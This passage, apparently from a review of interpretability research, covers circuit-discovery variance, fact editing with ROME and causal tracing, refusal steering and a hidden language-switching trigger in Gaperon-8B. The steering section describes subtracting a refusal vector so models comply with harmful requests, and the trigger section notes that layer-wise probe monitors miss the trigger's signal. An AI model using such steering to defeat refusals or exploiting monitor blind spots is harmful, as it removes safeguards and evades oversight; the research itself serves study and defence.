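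Scores also differed greatly from prompt to prompt. The interquartile range was as wide as 50%, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while failing on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes the most extreme scores to division by very small numbers. If switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the model's metric by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit scores 2,100%, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. In the paper's experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the worst scores tended to occur on prompts where the model's metric changed least. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the model's metric changed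 more.

This explains the outliers better than the spread among ordinary prompts, because an interquartile range excludes extreme values. Wu and colleagues also found that importance is distributed across more connections on prompts where the model's change is small, so a circuit of fixed size includes a smaller share of the total. They call the variation "largely benign", but the circuit leaves out relatively more of the computation on those prompts.

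### Part of the question, or an artefact

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a task depends on the ablation and the metric. If activations outside the circuit are replaced with zeros, the circuit has to include the parts of the model that detect that the sentence calls for a name. If they are replaced with averages over similar sentences, the averages retain that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name is right. Both circuits could be correct, just as the X-Proportion model has a different correct circuit for each kind of replacement value.

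A more sceptical view is that many of the connections in a published circuit are artefacts of the procedure and would not be found again if the search were repeated. To find out which view is right in a given case, one can check whether the change to the experiment also changed the question being tested. Replacing activations with zeros tests a different question about GPT-2 small than replacing them with averages. Changing the order of averaging, or the number of prompts used to calculate the replacement averages, leaves the question the same. Yet the IOI circuit's score rose steadily as the number of prompts grew, so part of the sensitivity must come from the procedure.

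### Testing published circuits statistically

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies three strict statistical tests to six published circuits, using Conmy and colleagues' experimental settings. Each test starts from a hypothesis that should hold for an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts, as it should if neither is better.
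- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit matters. The comparison is with connections from random paths added to the circuit, and removing a real connection should change the score more than removing an added one in over 90% of cases.

A circuit passes if the data do not lead to rejection of the hypothesis.

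| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The failures are more informative than the passes, because a test with too little data may fail to reject a false hypothesis. The paper does not measure how often this happens with the equivalence and independence tests. The induction and docstring circuits also come from very small models, and neither of the circuits from GPT-2 small passed any of the three tests.

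Removing about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, or about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, left the circuit equally faithful. A search could therefore return a substantially different set of connections that is just as faithful.

Two easier tests compare circuits with random subgraphs. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's connections, so their performance was not due to chance. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than removing the same number of connections from outside that circuit.

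When the researchers replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern for the IOI heads. The effect disappeared when the replacement values were zeros. Large damage after removal is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

### Repeating the search on resampled prompts

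Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, like the result of a poll. Their main method, the bootstrap, creates a new dataset of the same size by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original. They created 100 such datasets and ran the EAP-IG search on each, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

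They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. Circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
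|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same broader distribution | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than rewording them, which seems odd. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in a large dataset. The rows also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts. Circuits for that task had errors of about 0.75 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so leaving the task out probably lowered the average error for paraphrasing.

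They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under the bootstrap is at least 0.8. The overall average is 0.561, well below that minimum.

To find the source of the instability, they measured connection effects exactly for individual prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean, and with EAP estimates it often exceeded the mean. Both the model and the estimates therefore contribute to the variation.

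But an average can be reliable even when prompts differ widely. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 1,000 prompts is only about 1.6% of the mean. Strong connections should then stay in the circuit when the prompts are resampled, while those near the cut-off can easily be added or dropped. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index gives every connection equal weight and could hide a stable core.

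They also varied the search method and settings on fixed data. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this sometimes gave almost completely different circuits, with Jaccard indices as low as 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on Greater-Than. But these circuits were tiny. The two IOI circuits had six and nine connections and shared one, while the two Greater-Than circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three. Both IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence about whether good circuits would differ as much.

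Better estimates can remove some of the instability. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by an average gradient, as if the activation changed at a steady rate. CEAP, a method from Wu and colleagues, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change at that step.

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, with gradients of 1 and 10. CEAP gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, while EAP-IG gives 1 × 5.5 = 5.5. If the gradient stays constant within each step, the true change is 1.9.

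Wu and colleagues prove that, when the metric is a sum of separate branches, the kind of score CEAP uses ranks the branches by the size of their true effects, but EAP-IG's score may not. They compared the methods on samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000, using GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Across samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

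### Several circuits for one behaviour

More data and better estimates won't produce a unique answer if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues argued in an earlier paper that this is common. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that Méloux's team trained small networks on logical functions and checked every possible explanation. Many networks contained several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations fitted the same circuit, and the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

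A network that should output 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1 could compute either "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The outputs are identical for every input, so only tests on the intermediate steps could show which description fits. If the network contains both computations, each could form a perfect circuit, and a repeated search could find either one.

Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results do not prove that several valid circuits exist, because noise can also cause instability. Bayat Makou and colleagues addressed this by testing whether circuits with different connections also behave differently. Their models read five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the sixth. The corrupted prompts replaced the second occurrence of the five words with other random words.

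The researchers grouped words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits. Within each model, they used the same threshold for all conditions.

Circuits for different frequency bands looked slightly specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models but no larger than 0.032, similar to the variation between repeated searches. Only 21–27% of the connections in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three searches on the same band. Yet circuits performed almost equally well on their own sample and on other samples from the same band, with accuracy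 ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the models.

The sets of connections found for only one band seem to be alternative ways of completing the same computation, since they help almost as much on other bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by starting with a core of connections found in all five conditions and adding those found in a single condition. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band where the added connections were found and by 73.3 on the others. The same number of random connections added only 1 point. Connections shared by at least three conditions also closed nearly all of the gap between the core and the full circuit.

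They call the misleading difference "phantom specialization". To check their method, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and it detected both the structural and the functional difference.

The extra connections may still be slightly specialised. They helped their own band more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the use of corrupted activations, because the advantage disappeared with zero ablation. But the three largest models hardly worked under zero ablation, so there was little performance left to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger (4.8 to 6.9 points), but not statistically significant.

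The way a circuit is tested can also hide differences in its connections. The core's accuracy was 12–62% when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only its selected connections, and 51–99% when they kept every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected. For the IOI circuit, cutting connections instead of components had raised the score. Testing whole components can therefore make a circuit look better or worse than testing its connections.

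These results support the view that the circuits share a real mechanism, even though many individual connections may be accidents of the search. The evidence comes mostly from simple copying, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, so it may not extend to tasks that a model can solve in different ways.

### Different wording, different circuits

Wu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about wording. They took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in several templates, and found a circuit for each prompt. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They also report different circuits for different templates on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

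They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. A circuit averaged over several templates would combine different circuits, and the model might use yet another for a new template. They propose defining a task as the set of prompts for which the model uses the same circuit, instead of a set the researcher chooses.

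Random variation cannot easily explain the two groups, since circuits within each group resembled one another. But the main evidence is a difference in structure, and Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that circuits can share few connections and still be interchangeable. A more direct test would run a circuit from one template on prompts from the other. Wu and colleagues do give one example of a difference in function, where a circuit chosen to encourage plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs on another.

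The two studies also changed the input text in different ways. One replaced common words with rare ones, which preserves the order of the steps needed to copy a word. The other reworded sentences, which can move the subject or put other words between it and the verb, so the model may need different steps.

### Proofs for whole ranges of inputs

Every result so far comes from a finite set of prompts and replacement values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes search algorithms that use neural network verification, which proves how a network behaves across a continuous range of inputs. These algorithms can guarantee that the circuit agrees with the model throughout a chosen region of inputs, that it still agrees when the replacement values vary within a chosen range, and that it is minimal in a defined sense.

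Suppose a model computes 3x + 0.1y, where x and y lie between 0 and 1, and the circuit keeps x but fixes y at 0.5. The circuit's error is 0.1 × (0.5 − y), so it can't exceed 0.05 for any input in that range. If the replacement for y can also be anything between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 0.1 for any input or replacement value. Testing a thousand points could suggest these limits but not prove them.

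The experiments are on vision models, where a region might contain every image whose pixels each differ only slightly in brightness from those of a given image. On those models, the circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than circuits from standard searches. The approach suits text less well because text changes by whole tokens. One could define a region around a prompt's embeddings, but almost none of its points would correspond to text, and it would exclude most paraphrases.

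Such a proof would settle whether a circuit is faithful within the chosen region, but it would not show that the circuit is unique. If two components are redundant, a circuit with either one alone could match the model everywhere and contain nothing unnecessary.

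## Whether located components predict the effect of editing and steering

A circuit can be useful even if it isn't unique. If it shows researchers which part of a model to change, they could correct a factual error or prevent an unwanted response without retraining the whole model. Meng and colleagues claimed that this works for facts. They used causal tracing to locate facts in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, then replaced facts by changing the weights of one of those layers.

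### Writing a fact into one layer

The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of the subject, such as "Space Needle". The value is the matrix's output, from which later layers can read facts about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME uses gradient descent to find an output that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key produces this output.

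If W is the matrix, k the key and v the new value, the simplest such change is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Suppose k is (1, 0), W turns it into (2, 1), and the value for Paris is (0, 3). The edit adds the difference, (−2, 2), to the output for k, so k now produces (0, 3). The output for the unrelated key (0, 1) stays the same, and the output for a slightly similar key, (0.1, 1), changes by only (−0.2, 0.2). ROME's full formula also accounts for how often different keys occur in ordinary text, which helps protect other facts.

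Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL. Editing raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the false answer from 22.2% to 100%. When they reworded the prompt, the edited model preferred the false answer in 96.4% of cases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the right answer in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing.

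They also varied which layer and token they edited. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized to new wordings best at layer 18, near the peak of the tracing effects. They took this to confirm that the model stores facts there. But they compared averages over many facts, which can't show whether tracing an individual fact reveals the best layer for editing it.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

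*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether located components predict the effect of editing, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT can change facts in GPT-J by editing layers 4–9, but causal tracing located many facts in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20.

For each fact and layer, they calculated two numbers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when a researcher restores five MLP layers centred on that layer, at whichever token gives the largest effect. The rewrite score measures the success of an edit:

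rewrite score = (probability of the new answer after editing − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

If an edit raises the probability that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden from 0.01 to 0.96, the score is 0.95 / 0.99 = 0.96.

If tracing showed where to edit, the two numbers should rise together. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

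| Factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how easily ROME changes an answer. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The variance explained by the choice of layer therefore probably comes mostly from failures at the last layer. Scores at the other layers varied little, so tracing had little variation to explain there.

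However, the result doesn't depend entirely on this. It also held for rewordings and for similar subjects, in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2%.

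One of these goals was to make the model give the right answer even with noise added to the subject's embeddings. This has no practical use, but it has the same input and aim as causal tracing. Tracing results were most strongly related to editing success for this goal, explaining about 3% more of the variance when the edits were made by fine-tuning. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

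### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Suppose tracing finds five layers that each add 1 to the signal for "Seattle". Editing a different layer to add 10 to the signal for "Paris" would change the answer, even though the five layers still add a total of 5 to "Seattle". A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer had stored the old fact.

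Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, citing a study in which changing the order of a transformer's layers made little difference. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, so they find their own explanation surprising and leave it for others to test. If the conjecture is right, tracing might still identify a suitable range of layers, but it would be little help in choosing which layer in that range to edit.

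*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits the idea that edits override a stored fact rather than replace it. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream to logits after each layer to see when an answer first appears. For "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (the start of "South Africa") became the most probable token at layer 42 of 48. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the answer to "Germany", "Germany" was already the most probable token at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace, one would expect the new answer to appear at about the same depth as the old one. Editing layer 7, where causal tracing located the fact, gave similar results.

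Benz and colleagues also found that the traced layer can change with the prompt's wording. For three prompts about the Eiffel Tower's location, the traced layers were 16, 12 and 20. These individual cases don't show how often this happens.

An edit can also fail because of the editing method rather than the location. ROME divides its update by a number that depends on the key, like kᵀk in the simplified formula. If that number is 0.001 instead of 1, the update is 1,000 times as large. Benz and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that the update can become very large when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Changing the answer to "China is located on the continent of" to "Antarctica" raised the model's perplexity on other text about 50-fold. Edits to "Germany" in the middle of a prompt and to "Sri Lanka", which has more than one token, did no such damage.

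### Carrying information, changing behaviour and being the best target

The dispute over facts involves three claims, each of which needs a different test.

| Claim | Test | Result for facts |
|---|---|---|
| The part carries the information. | Restore its activation in a corrupted run. | Restoring the middle MLP layers partly recovered the answer. |
| Changing the part changes the behaviour. | Edit or remove it and measure the output. | ROME nearly always changed the answer. |
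| The part is the best place to intervene. | Make the same change elsewhere and compare the effects and side effects. | Tracing a fact did not predict which layer was best. |

Researchers often support a claim about where a behaviour is located in a model by changing that part and showing that the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether changing another part would have worked as well. They still say causal tracing gives useful information about which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

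Editing methods still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) applies it to six models and edits the seven adjacent MLP layers with the greatest total effect, which are layers 2–8 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) chooses layers 3–10 of Gemma 2 2B because blocking the MLP layers there reduces the tracing effect most, compared with blocking attention. It also compares edits in eight ranges of layers. Both studies choose one range for the whole model rather than a layer for each fact. Average tracing effects may still identify a good default range despite the fact-by-fact results, but confirming this requires comparing edits across ranges.

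Friedman and Song reverse the usual order by using an edit to locate components. They replace the model's MLP layers with a trained approximation made of about 426,000 features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, they look for features that have become active, which should help produce "Rome", and features that have become inactive, which should have helped produce "Paris".

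To test this, they strengthened or suppressed these features in the unedited model. The table compares the effect of the top 5% of features with that of the same number of features chosen only for their influence on the answer. The figures are changes in the answer's logit relative to the average logit, over 24 edits.

| Goal | Features that changed after the edit | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|
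| Raise the new answer | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Lower the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, after filtering | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The filter removed features that changed no more than features typically did on prompts about unedited facts. Changing the selected features had the predicted effect, but they were clearly better targets only for raising the new answer. Friedman and Song used the strength that worked best for each set, so the effects are upper limits. Some of the apparent changes may also be approximation errors, because their approximation of the model became less accurate on the edited fact.

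### How refusal steering spreads through a model

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. A steering vector for refusal can be computed as the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones. Adding the vector to the residual stream makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

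Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used patching to trace how steering affects the output. They compared a steered and an unsteered run on the same prompt. They used EAP-IG to estimate each connection's effect at each response token where the two runs favoured different words, then averaged the estimates. The resulting circuits recovered 85% of the steering effect on logit difference.

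| Model | Connections in the circuit | Connections from the steering layer onwards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 | 8,790 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 | 124,441 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16,100 | 195,865 | 8% |

Keeping only the connections outside the circuit recovered almost nothing. In Gemma and Llama, random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. Cheng and colleagues also trained steering vectors in two other ways. Although these vectors pointed in rather different directions, their circuits shared about 90% or more of their connections and worked almost as well when swapped.

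The circuits contain a small share of the connections, but in the larger models that is still thousands of connections. Other behaviours can be similarly spread out. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing, as in "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". Reaching the same 85% faithfulness required 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in three other models. These percentages are not directly comparable with the refusal percentages, because the refusal percentages exclude connections before the steering layer.

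Most of the strongest connections in the refusal circuits led into the values of attention heads or into MLP layers, and almost none led into the queries or keys. Cheng and colleagues could therefore test the prediction that steering would still work if it couldn't change the attention weights, which depend only on queries and keys.

They generated new responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests while blocking different effects of the steering vector. The table gives the loss of steering performance in percentage points, averaged across the three models and both sets of requests.

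| Effect of steering that they blocked | Loss |
|---|---|
| Any change in attention weights | 8.8 |
| Any change in attention values | 64.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP layers | 45.2 |

The prediction was largely right. Steering still made Gemma comply with 74% of harmful requests when attention weights were frozen, compared with 80% when they were not. This result is stronger evidence than the faithfulness scores, because the models had to write complete responses under the intervention.

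Cheng and colleagues also used patching to find which of the vector's entries mattered. They could set about 85% of the entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama while keeping most of the effect. A simpler method, zeroing the smallest entries first, worked until about 80% were removed, so patching was mainly useful for making the vectors sparser than that.

These experiments support the claim that changing the located parts changes the behaviour. They don't show where steering works best, because Cheng and colleagues steered each model only at the layer where the simple difference of averages had performed best. Cheng and colleagues note that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2026) address that question by using patching on an unsteered model to choose which attention heads to steer.

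### Removing a language-switching trigger

Kulumba and colleagues describe a three-phase circuit in Gaperon-8B, a model that continues English text in French when given a Latin trigger. Attention heads in layers 3–7 gather the trigger at the last token, the signal passes through the middle layers, and the last MLP layer turns it into higher scores for French words. They measured how much of the effect individual patches restored, so the circuit has no connection count or faithfulness score comparable with those for refusal.

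Restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs, second only to the last MLP layer. But in preliminary tests, zeroing that output or removing the layer's heads one at a time didn't weaken the trigger enough to confirm the layer's importance. Kulumba and colleagues leave its role open. Other components might compensate for its removal, or the patch's effect might have depended on the corrupted run around it.

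Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish French from English at each layer. In layers 17–26, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, although the signal that would produce French was already present. A monitor that checked for French in those layers would miss this signal. They suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one for ordinary French. But they could not find a stable direction for French in most of these layers, so the patching results are better evidence for the signal than its geometry.

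The trigger's signal has to pass through the last token's position. Corrupting that position at any layer removed the trigger's effect completely, as the circuit predicts, but it also damaged the model's other abilities. This is unsurprising, since the model uses the same position to compute its next token on any prompt. The last MLP layer is a narrower target, but it processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, so it is difficult to disable the trigger there without harming the model's normal use of French.
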